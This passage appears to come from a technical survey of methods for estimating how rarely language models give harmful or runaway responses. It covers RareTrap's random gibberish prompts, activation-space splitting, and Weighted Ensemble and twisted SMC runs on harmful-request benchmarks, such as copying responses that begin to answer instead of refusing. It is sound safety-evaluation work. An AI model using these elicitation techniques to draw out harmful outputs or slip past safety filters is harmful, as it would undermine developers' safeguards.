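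Neural networks can have a great many routes to failure. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports a huge number of dominating points, the most probable failures in different parts of the failure region, for a digit classifier with two layers of only 20 neurons each. Losing a few of thousands of routes of similar size hardly changes the total, but the estimate goes badly wrong when one route is rare at the intermediate levels and contributes most of the final probability. The scores at those levels do not reveal such a route, so the evaluator needs separate tests for it.

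## Language models with random prompts: substitutes for a missing input distribution

User prompts come as a log of what people have typed, and no formula gives the probability of any other prompt. The density ratio f(x*)/f(x), which the Metropolis–Hastings rule requires for every proposed change, is therefore unavailable. Researchers have tried substituting either an artificial prompt distribution with a known density or a distribution fitted to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

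### Why the standard kernel fails on prompts

Suppose an evaluator has a million logged prompts. The simplest reference distribution gives each one a probability of 10^-6 and every other text zero. If the kernel changes one word of a logged prompt, the result is almost certainly not in the log, so the ratio is zero and the kernel rejects the change. The kernel could instead jump between logged prompts, but then the evaluator could just as well score all million directly.

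Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model's output as the reference distribution, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The evaluator can then calculate the ratios, and the estimate applies to the prompts that the second model would write. Random edits still work badly. If replacing a word at random makes a sentence 10,000 times less probable, the kernel accepts only one such change in 10,000. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt proposes more natural text, but the acceptance rule must then also include the probability of the reverse rewrite, as Gideoni and Gal explain in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026).

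Text is also discrete, so the smallest change to a prompt is one token, whereas a pixel can change by 1%. Replacing "water" with "ammonia" in "Can I mix bleach with water?" changes the answer from routine cleaning advice to a warning about toxic gas. The new harm score may be only weakly related to the old one, in which case starting the kernel at a high-scoring particle helps little.

Changing one token at a time is slow even when the kernel accepts many of the changes. With T = 20 and an acceptance rate of 30%, a copied particle ends up with about six new tokens. A 200-token prompt would still share 97% of its tokens with the original.

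### From a Gaussian vector to a prompt

Eshra and colleagues avoid the missing density by moving a vector of Gaussian numbers and translating it into a prompt before each model call. They call the method RareTrap. The translation uses the token embeddings of a small surrogate model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a language model. The procedure has four steps:

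1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. For each of 40 prompt positions ℓ, calculate e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings, R_ℓ is a rotation specific to the position, and Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space.
3. At each position, choose the token whose embedding is closest to e_ℓ.
4. Convert the 40 tokens to text, send it to the tested model and score the response.

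The researchers draw Q and the rotations at random only once, so a given z always produces the same prompt. The probability of a prompt is the Gaussian probability of the set of vectors z that produce it. The method does not need to calculate this probability, because the kernel works on z, whose density is known. The embeddings come from the surrogate, so the method needs no access to the tested model's internals.

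RareTrap then runs subset simulation with 1,000 particles and keeps a tenth of them at each level. The kernel shifts each of the 200 numbers by a random amount, accepts or rejects each shift according to the Gaussian density, and compares the resulting vector's score with the current level.

This solves the density problem but not the discreteness problem. All vectors in a given region of the 200-dimensional space produce the same prompt and therefore the same score, and the score can jump at the region's boundary. A very small step may leave the prompt unchanged and waste a model call, while a larger one may change many tokens at once, because every position depends on all 200 numbers.

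The prompts are unreadable strings of characters from several writing systems. One likely reason is that the projection, with 200 dimensions out of 4,096, retains on average only 5% of the variance among embeddings. The points e_ℓ therefore stay close to the average embedding, where rarely used tokens tend to lie.

### Results for twelve language models

Eshra and colleagues tested two kinds of runaway response, those of at least 20,000 tokens and those with extreme repetition. To score repetition, they calculated the share of two-token sequences in a response that are distinct, did the same for three-token and four-token sequences, and subtracted the product of the three shares from 1. If a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, just above the threshold of 0.99.

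Each run begins with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them exceed the threshold, the run stops and reports their share, as in direct sampling. If fewer do, the run draws another 800 prompts and starts splitting, with 900 new model calls per level. Runs stopped after the first 200 prompts in 16 of the 40 evaluations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives the estimated probabilities with the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B and with a second surrogate, which is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, and the tested model itself for the other eight.

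| Model | Length, Qwen3-0.6B | Length, second surrogate | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.088% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
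| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.041% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

The experiments also covered two commercial models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate and response length as the score. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 3.4 × 10^-4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. For Claude at medium effort, the estimated probability of reaching 6,000 tokens was 2.3 × 10^-4. Both models sampled their tokens at random, so these figures average over both prompts and responses. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the user would have seen no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent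 to Claude, so the Claude figures describe the model together with its filter. If blocked prompts never lead to long responses, the rate among the prompts that pass is about 3.7 times as high.

To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four configurations (two for length and two for repetition) and compared the results with direct sampling. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that this comparison covers. None of their estimates is below 2 × 10^-4, so the method is untested at 10^-6.

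In the range studied, splitting is moderately more efficient than direct sampling. The estimate of 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning took 2,800 calls. Direct sampling with the same number of calls would find about 3.7 cases on average, which gives a relative error of 52%. The splitting estimate would ideally have a relative error of 16%, but correlation between the samples raises it.

Another set of results suggests that the real errors are larger than the ideal ones. The researchers raised the length threshold for four configurations and kept the other settings the same. Raising the threshold cannot increase the true probability, but two of the estimates rose. The estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B went from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B went from 0.39% at 20,000 to 0.76% at 32,768. If each estimate had only its ideal error of 12–14%, chance would rarely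 produce such increases. They could come from correlated samples or from a new draw of the random matrices, which would define a different prompt distribution.

### The effect of the surrogate

Eshra and colleagues report that changing the surrogate changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest ratio in the table is 59, for the length of Nemotron-Nano-9B's responses. Neither surrogate gave consistently higher values. When each model was its own surrogate, Nemotron-Nano-9B's estimated probability of producing a very long response was 29 times Mistral's. When Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate for both, Mistral's was about ten times Nemotron-Nano-9B's.

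These differences come from the surrogates, not from splitting. Each surrogate defines a different set of prompts with different probabilities, so the estimates are of different quantities. With a common surrogate, all models receive the same prompts, and the comparison between them is fair for those prompts but may not hold for others.

The prompt length and the number of dimensions also affect the probability of a very long response. For Qwen3-14B with the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B, lengthening the prompt from 20 to 80 tokens reduced this probability from 1.0% to 0.086%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same change raised it from 13.5% to 26%. Increasing the number of dimensions from 100 to 400 made very long responses from Qwen3-14B about seven times as likely.

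The researchers also replaced the map from Gaussian numbers to embeddings with a simpler random projection that ignores how the embeddings are distributed. The median response of Nemotron-Nano-9B reached the limit of 20,003 tokens with the original map, but was 592 tokens long with the simpler one. Runaway responses are therefore typical of this model under the first artificial input distribution and rare under the second, and neither distribution resembles what users type.

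Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The responses support that reading. Many begin by noting that the prompt is unreadable and that it would be best to ask for clarification, then continue for thousands of tokens. One response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contains the sentence "I'm confused" and still runs to the limit. This defect wastes computing time, and developers can use the prompts to fix it. But a model's tendency to ramble on gibberish is poor evidence of how often it would help a user commit a crime. Length and repetition are also easy to score with a fixed rule, and they rise in steps that splitting can follow, although many responses can tie. Nobody has shown that a harm score from a judge would work as well on such prompts.

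The same approach would be more useful with a realistic generator. A language model trained on user prompts turns random numbers into text when it samples each token, so a kernel could change those random numbers instead of the text. The estimate would then apply only to the generator's prompts, so it would leave out any harm from a kind of prompt that real users send once in a million queries but the generator never produces.

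### A benchmark with known probabilities

The second substitute comes from work on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, described earlier. The benchmark uses 2^32 random prompts to measure the probability that a small language model ranks a given token first, which is between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

The prompts come from eight artificial distributions, with 21 to 34 tokens per prompt. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces the words "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. The tokens are independent, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For most combinations of a model and a distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens at random.

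Two of the four methods tested use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution h that makes the target more common than it is under the original distribution f, then weights each success by f(x)/h(x). A success on a prompt that is 1,000 times as probable under h as under f counts as a thousandth of a success.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's logit, the model's raw score for it as the next token. ITGIS then samples tokens with higher estimates more often, but it still draws each position independently, so it fails if the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end of the prompt. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it changes one token at a time in a complete prompt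 and samples prompts with a high target logit more often.

The other two methods extrapolate from the activations of random prompts. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each of 65,536 activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. Its estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial activations that give the target the highest logit. This calculation treats the two parts as independent, which is a stronger condition than uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its results improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling, so they conclude that the independence assumption limits it.

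In their comparison, importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, while Gaussian Logit Difference barely beat using the same constant estimate for every token. They remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a prompt that produces the target. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

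Splitting could run directly on these prompts. A kernel that picks a position at random and redraws its token from the known distribution leaves the reference distribution unchanged, so it would only have to reject changes that put the score below the current level. ARC mentions that Webb and colleagues' splitting method could suit this setting, although it would still need to find prompts that produce the target. Testing splitting on this benchmark would show how much difficulty discrete text causes for it when the density is known, but the published comparisons do not include such a test.

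### Splitting on internal activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) moved the search from prompts to activations with a method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). In the benchmark's models, the next token depends on the prompt only through the final layer's activation at the last position, which is a list of 512 numbers. These numbers vary continuously, so a kernel can change them by small amounts.

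Its score for an activation is

g = (logit of the target token) − (highest logit of any other token).

The model outputs the target token when g is above zero. A target that trails the top token by 2 is closer to being output than one that trails by 10, so the score can guide splitting even when the target is never the top token.

The method then needs a reference density for activations. Parulekar and Liu run 65,536 random prompts through the model, collect the activations and rescale them so that the 512 coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one. They model the rescaled activations with a prior in which each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The probability of a value above 6 is about one in 1,000 under this distribution, compared with one in a billion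 under a standard Gaussian.

The run starts with 2,000 particles drawn from the collected activations. At each level it keeps the top 40%, replaces the rest with copies of those, and applies 900 kernel steps to every particle. Reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels and 41 million scores. Each score requires only the model's last calculation, from the activation to the logits. An estimate still takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD, and three to seven times as long as with importance sampling.

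If u is the current activation and π the prior density, the kernel proposes

u* = u + η∇ln π(u) + √(2η) W,

where η is the step size and W a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The gradient term pulls the particle towards more probable activations. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects for this pull. The gradient belongs to the prior and not to the score, so it does not push particles towards the rare event. The levels alone do that. For one coordinate, the gradient of ln π is −6u/(5 + u²), which is −1 at u = 1 and −0.57 at u = 10. With a Gaussian prior it would be −1 and −10. The heavier tail therefore lets particles stay at extreme values.

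In tuning tests on more common tokens, a random walk without the gradient had about twice the error score of this kernel, even with twice as many steps. A Gaussian prior had about five times the error score of the Student-t prior.

### The ranking under different penalties

Comparing methods on this benchmark requires a rule for scoring errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

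p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so rare and less rare tokens count equally. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone who believes the probability is p expects the lowest penalty by reporting p. But the penalty is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

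Their alternative is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. Without its optional extra weight for rarer events, it is

p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. An underestimate covers values of t below p, where the factor (t + ε)^(−α) is larger, so a higher α penalises underestimates more. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the penalties with ε = 0.

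| Error in the estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Parulekar and Liu scored GA-AMLS, QLD and the two importance sampling methods without adjusting the estimates. They also corrected a programming error that had made QLD look worse. The next table gives the average losses over the eight prompt distributions.

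| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same loss as QLD for the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD has by far the lowest loss for all three models. Importance sampling, which performed best in the original comparison, has the highest loss in every case because some of its estimates are zero. With the ε used for α = 2, a single estimate of zero for a token with a probability of 10^-7 gives a loss of about 300,000.

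QLD does well at α = 2 because its estimates are usually too high. If a method is exactly right for 11 of 12 tokens and 1,000 times too low for the last, its average penalty at α = 2 is 83. Multiplying all 12 estimates by 84 makes 11 of them 84 times too high, but reduces the average penalty to 3.9. An evaluator who worries about missing harms may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates. But QLD's upward bias is a side effect of its independence assumption and grows for the rarest tokens, so it is not a dependable safety margin.

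The reference values are also somewhat uncertain, because the rarest tokens appeared only a few times in the 2^32 prompts. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. The advantage of GA-AMLS is clearest for rare tokens. It had a lower loss than QLD in all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 appearances (probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 × 10^-8), while QLD was better in two of the three for tokens with more than 2,000.

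### Severe underestimates and the tail of the prior

GA-AMLS loses at α = 2 mainly because a few of its estimates are far too low. In the two-layer model, the hexadecimal prompts alone account for 93% of its total loss. Repeating the runs does not reveal these errors. In the settings that Parulekar and Liu repeated, the median spread between runs for the same token was at most a factor of about 1.3, while the errors varied between tokens by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000.

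Poor mixing does not seem to be the main cause. The kernel's acceptance rate was close to its 57% target, even in the runs with severe underestimates. In the runs the researchers examined, the scores became nearly independent after about ten steps, and each level has 900 steps. These checks can miss a separate route to the event if no particle has taken that route, but a test of the prior gave a more direct explanation.

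Parulekar and Liu reran the method with different tails on 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as the degrees of freedom go to infinity.

| Prior | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
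| Gaussian | 92% |

The estimates for two other prompt distributions hardly changed. Another test replaced the independent coordinates with a prior in which all coordinates become extreme together, and the one severe underestimate at five degrees of freedom disappeared. One token out of 12 is weak evidence that the new prior made a difference, but the increase from none to 11 severe underestimates as the tail gets thinner is hard to attribute to chance.

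Small errors in the prior can compound over many levels. A probability of 10^-8 takes about 20 levels when 40% of the particles survive each one. If the prior understates the chance of survival by a factor of 1.4 at every level, the final estimate is about 840 times too low. More particles or a longer burn-in would only bring the estimate closer to this wrong value.

The 65,536 collected activations contain almost no information about events with a probability of 10^-9, so the estimate depends on the tail shape that the researchers assume. Five degrees of freedom worked well in tuning on tokens with probabilities of 10^-5 to 10^-3, which direct sampling can measure, but two priors that agree in that range may still differ greatly at 10^-9. An evaluator can at least repeat the run with several tails. If the estimates differ a thousandfold, the assumed tail determines the result, and a confidence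 interval based on the number of particles would be misleading.

The kernel may also reach activations that no prompt produces. GA-AMLS can assign probability to such combinations of 512 numbers, which would make the estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu do not regard their estimates as safety guarantees and recommend combining them with tests on actual inputs.

The benchmark is also much simpler than the problem that motivates it. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about one token could filter it out. Harmful behaviour usually spans many tokens, and each token depends on activations at all the earlier positions, so a single list of 512 numbers no longer determines the outcome. Nobody has tested whether a simple prior is adequate for the activations of a large model, even for a single token.

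## Language models with a fixed prompt: splitting unfinished responses

When the prompt is fixed, only the response is random, so the evaluator no longer needs to know how probable a prompt is. The model samples the response one token at a time from probabilities that it computes itself. The probability of a complete response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The evaluator can therefore stop the model partway through a response, copy the unfinished text and let the model continue each copy with fresh random numbers. Each continuation is an exact sample from the model's distribution given the text so far, so the method does not need burn-in, a surrogate or a specially designed transition kernel.

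The result is the elicitation probability of that one prompt. The model has to sample at random, because under deterministic decoding all copies would end the same way. The starting particles can also hold different prompts from a log. No step changes a prompt, so the missing density doesn't matter, but only the prompts in the starting population can contribute to the estimate. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) also mention having a second language model play the user. Splitting could then begin while the simulated user is still writing.

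In the best case, splitting takes far less computation than direct sampling. Suppose that a response has to pass six recognisable stages to become harmful, and that every response at a given stage has the same one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. The formula for fixed levels then gives N × CV² = 54, so estimating p = 10^-6 with an error of 10% takes 5,400 particles instead of 100 million direct samples. Each particle takes about as much computation as one full response.

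Let h(x) be the probability that, when the model completes the unfinished response x, the harm score is above the threshold. An evaluator who knew h could easily decide which unfinished responses to copy. In practice h is unknown, so the evaluator uses a progress coordinate as a substitute.

### Bins, copies and weights

Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted to language models, comes from physics, where researchers have used it since 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It works as follows:

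1. Start N particles with an empty response and a weight of 1/N each.
2. Let the model extend every response to the next checkpoint, for example by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Sort the responses into bins according to the progress coordinate, and add up the weights in each bin to get its total W.
4. Give each occupied bin a number of places n, with N places overall. Fill them by drawing n times, with replacement, from the bin's particles in proportion to their weights. Each copy gets the weight W/n.
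5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete. The estimate of p is the total weight of the responses that score above the threshold.

Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of particles, even if its weight is small. For example, suppose a run has eight particles and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, six responses to a dangerous question have begun with a refusal and two have begun to answer it.

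| Checkpoint | Bin | Particles before | Total weight | Particles after | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 6 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | Answer | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | Refusal | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | General answer | 3 | 0.1875 | 3 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | Detailed instructions | 1 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.03125 |

If one of the two responses with detailed instructions ends above the threshold and the other seven responses don't, the estimate is 1/32. With eight direct samples, the smallest nonzero estimate would be 1/8. Unlike subset simulation, the method keeps some unpromising responses, with large weights, in case one of them turns harmful later.

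### The proof that any progress coordinate is unbiased

Consider the sum

S = Σ wᵢ h(xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of particle i and xᵢ its unfinished response. At the start every response is empty, so each h equals p, the weights add up to 1, and S = p. At the end h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so S is the estimate. It remains to show that neither extending nor copying changes the average of S.

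Extending a response changes its h, but the average of the new h over all the ways the model could continue equals the old h. For example, a response with h = 0.1 might have a 20% chance of moving to h = 0.5 and an 80% chance of moving to h = 0, which averages to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The weights stay the same during this step.

When copying, each of the n draws in a bin picks particle i with probability wᵢ/W, and each copy gets the weight W/n. The copies of particle i therefore have an average total weight of

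n × (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) = wᵢ.

The bins and the numbers of places cancel out, so the average of S stays the same through every step, and the average estimate is exactly p for any N. The evaluator can even change the progress coordinate during the run, provided that every occupied bin gets at least one place and each decision uses only what the run has produced so far. Bréhier and colleagues' result, described earlier, gives the same freedom in ranking paths.

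### The variance from a poor progress coordinate

A poor coordinate makes the estimate noisier. The copying step at one checkpoint adds a variance of

Σ (W²/n) × V,

summed over the bins, where V is the weighted variance of h among the particles in a bin. If all of them have the same h, it doesn't matter which ones the draws pick, and copying adds nothing. The coordinate therefore doesn't have to estimate h correctly. It only has to group responses with similar prospects.

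Extending the responses adds a second term, the sum of each particle's squared weight times the variance of its h over the next stretch. A few particles with large weights and high variance in h can dominate this sum.

Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^-5, and we run 1,000 particles with a single checkpoint. The coordinate selects 1% of the responses, which fill 500 of the 1,000 places. The table shows results for three such coordinates. The gain is the number of direct samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number of particles.

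| Responses that the coordinate picks out | CV | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| The source of all the harm | 145% | 48 |
| The source of half the harm | 1,000% | 1.0 |
| A group unrelated to the harm | 1,400% | 0.5 |

The second case is the most misleading. Half the harm comes from the other 99% of responses, which share 500 places, so a harmful response among them has a weight of about 0.002, or 200 times the true probability of harm. Only one run in 400 contains such a response. The other runs give estimates that average half the true probability, and their output doesn't show that anything is missing.

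Liu and colleagues also showed that the best number of places for each bin is proportional to W√H, where H is the variance of h at the next checkpoint among responses now in the bin. They divide the places equally because H is unknown in practice. With equal division, adding bins can increase the variance of the estimate. Doubling the number of bins lowers it only if the sum of W²H falls by more than half.

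No coordinate can reduce the error that arises before the first checkpoint. If a single unlikely token takes a response from almost harmless to almost certainly harmful, there is no intermediate stage to copy, and the method must draw that token by chance, just as direct sampling does.

### Toxic stories from a small model

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. In one prompt, a girl finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it, and the text ends with "when suddenly". The rare event was a continuation that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. Direct sampling with 1,048,576 responses estimated its probability as 1.24 × 10^-5. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 particles, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 seeds.

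The researchers compared several progress coordinates. The simplest was the classifier's score for the unfinished story. Others also used the model's internal representations (its activations for each token). At the early checkpoints, a clustering algorithm put stories with similar representations into the same bin. From the eighth checkpoint or a later one, depending on the version, the score determined the bins. A control assigned the bins at random. The table shows results for the versions that switched to the score at the eighth checkpoint.

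| Progress coordinate | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then score | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.00 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 1.25 × 10^-5 | 2.07 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.19 × 10^-5 | 2.93 × 10^-5 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
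| Score alone | 1.86 × 10^-5 | 4.79 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 × 10^-5 | 7.00 × 10^-5 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Even with the best coordinate, the spread between runs is larger than the mean. It is 161% of the reference probability, compared with 237% for direct sampling on the same budget. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million responses, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling. This reduction is much smaller than in the best case above.

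Direct sampling with 14,336 responses would find nothing 84% of the time, while Weighted Ensemble with the best coordinate nearly always gives a positive estimate. An evaluator could easily trust this estimate too much. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes approximately normal for large N if the bins are fixed in advance, but clusters computed from the particles don't meet this condition. In any case, an estimate that can't be negative and has a standard deviation above its mean is strongly skewed, so the usual normal confidence interval would be misleading.

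Splitting on the score alone did worse than direct sampling, even though 97.3% of its final particles were toxic stories, compared with 76.7% for the best coordinate. An unfinished story's score measures how toxic the text already is, and most stories that later turn toxic seem harmless at first. The run therefore discards many of them early and replaces them with copies from a few families, so a high share of toxic stories is not evidence of a precise estimate.

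All these gains are rough. The reference probability rests on 13 toxic stories, which gives it an error of 28%, and the average of 40 runs with the best coordinate has an error of about 25%, so their agreement to within 4% is partly luck. The shares of zero estimates are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that only 34 of the runs entered the table. If so, only three runs with random bins found the event, and the figure of 0.18 depends on them. The three coordinates based on representations were also selected from a larger set of layers and switching points, so the best of them probably looks better than it would on a new prompt.

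### Harmful requests to larger models

Liu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that has its own judge and covers six categories of harmful requests. They did five runs of 1,024 responses each and took the reference values from 10,000 direct samples. The table gives the Llama results for three categories and the spread that direct sampling would have on the same budget.

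| Category | Reference | Spread of direct sampling | Score alone | Representations, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | ± 0.50 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.23 ± 0.52 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | ± 0.60 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 3.19 ± 0.76 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | ± 0.16 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |

If the published spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, Weighted Ensemble did no better than direct sampling for disinformation and hate, the two common categories. It did better for illegal goods, where its spread was less than half as large, though there were only five runs. The shares of harmful responses among the final particles fit this pattern. For disinformation (2.9%) and hate (2.3%), they were close to or below the rates under ordinary sampling. For illegal goods (0.6%), the share was more than twice the ordinary rate.

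These events are also hundreds or thousands of times as common as the story event, so direct sampling can measure them with little compute. The test shows that the method runs on a modern model, but not whether internal representations would guide a run towards a harm with a probability of 10^-6.

### Learned guidance

Weighted Ensemble can only copy what the model happens to write. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, introduced for language models in 2024, also changes the probabilities of the next tokens. It trains a function v(x), called a twist, to approximate h(x), and draws each token with a probability proportional to

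(the model's probability of the token) × v(the response with that token added).

The run then has to correct for the changed probabilities. *Foresight* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimator for other random processes, lays out the steps. After each stretch of the response, a particle gets the weight

u = (model's probability ÷ drawing probability) × v(new response)/v(old response),

with v set to 1 at the start and, at the end, to 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The run multiplies its estimate by the average weight and redraws the particles in proportion to their weights. The product of all the averages is an unbiased estimate of p, provided that the twist never rules out a response that could become harmful.

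Suppose a model begins 1% of its responses with "Sure". One in 1,000 of those responses becomes harmful, and no others do, so p = 10^-5. A perfect twist is 0.001 after "Sure" and zero after any other opening. Every particle then begins with "Sure" and gets the weight 0.01 × 0.001 = 10^-5. If the twist stays perfect, all later weights are 1 and a single particle gives the exact answer. But if other openings can also lead to harm and the twist is zero for them, the run never samples them and the estimate is too low. If the twist for those openings is much too small rather than zero, the estimate is unbiased, but their contribution comes from rare particles with very large weights.

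Learning a good twist is difficult because it takes examples of the rare event, which random responses seldom contain. A graded score helps because responses that come close to the event are also useful for training. According to Xun and colleagues, Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC (Zixuan Liu and three co-authors, August 2026) uses a classifier's score as a curriculum, training the twist on responses with higher and higher scores.

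This applies splitting to the training. If each of the six levels in the running example gets its own round, 1,000 random responses give the first round about 100 examples. If the trained twist then reliably produces responses above the first level, about one in ten of those also passes the second, so the next round again has plenty of examples. But each round depends on the one before, so a kind of harm missing from the early examples may never enter the training.

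Xun and colleagues object that most harms, such as an agent trying to hack a website, don't come in degrees, and that a graded signal has to be designed separately for each behaviour. Their benchmark therefore labels each finished response only as showing the behaviour or not, and it leaves out methods that need graded scores, including the multilevel one. It has 21 tasks with probabilities from 10^-5 to 10^-1, such as getting Qwen3.5-0.8B to use a profane word. To obtain true examples, the researchers sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts.

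None of the earlier training methods, including twist training, was more efficient than plain fine-tuning on examples found by direct sampling. Most of the large errors came from the rarest tasks, where the methods found too few examples to learn from. Fine-tuning needed about a million model calls to do as well as instructing the model to misbehave. The benchmark measures how closely the generated examples match the true ones, not the error of an estimated probability, but guidance that produces unrepresentative examples also tends to produce uneven weights.

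The objection also applies to Weighted Ensemble when the score is its only coordinate, because a yes-or-no judge gives almost every unfinished response the same answer. Clustering internal representations doesn't require a graded score, though the versions tested switched to one later.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, twisted sequential Monte Carlo did worse than Weighted Ensemble with the best coordinates. For the cabinet story, its spread between runs was 4.31 × 10^-5, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.47. For illegal goods, all five runs estimated zero, although 1,024 direct samples would contain two or three harmful responses on average. A budget of 1,024 leaves little to train on. The comparison left out the multilevel version but included the method of *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which samples from a deliberately altered model and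 reweights the results.

### Changing the threshold after the run

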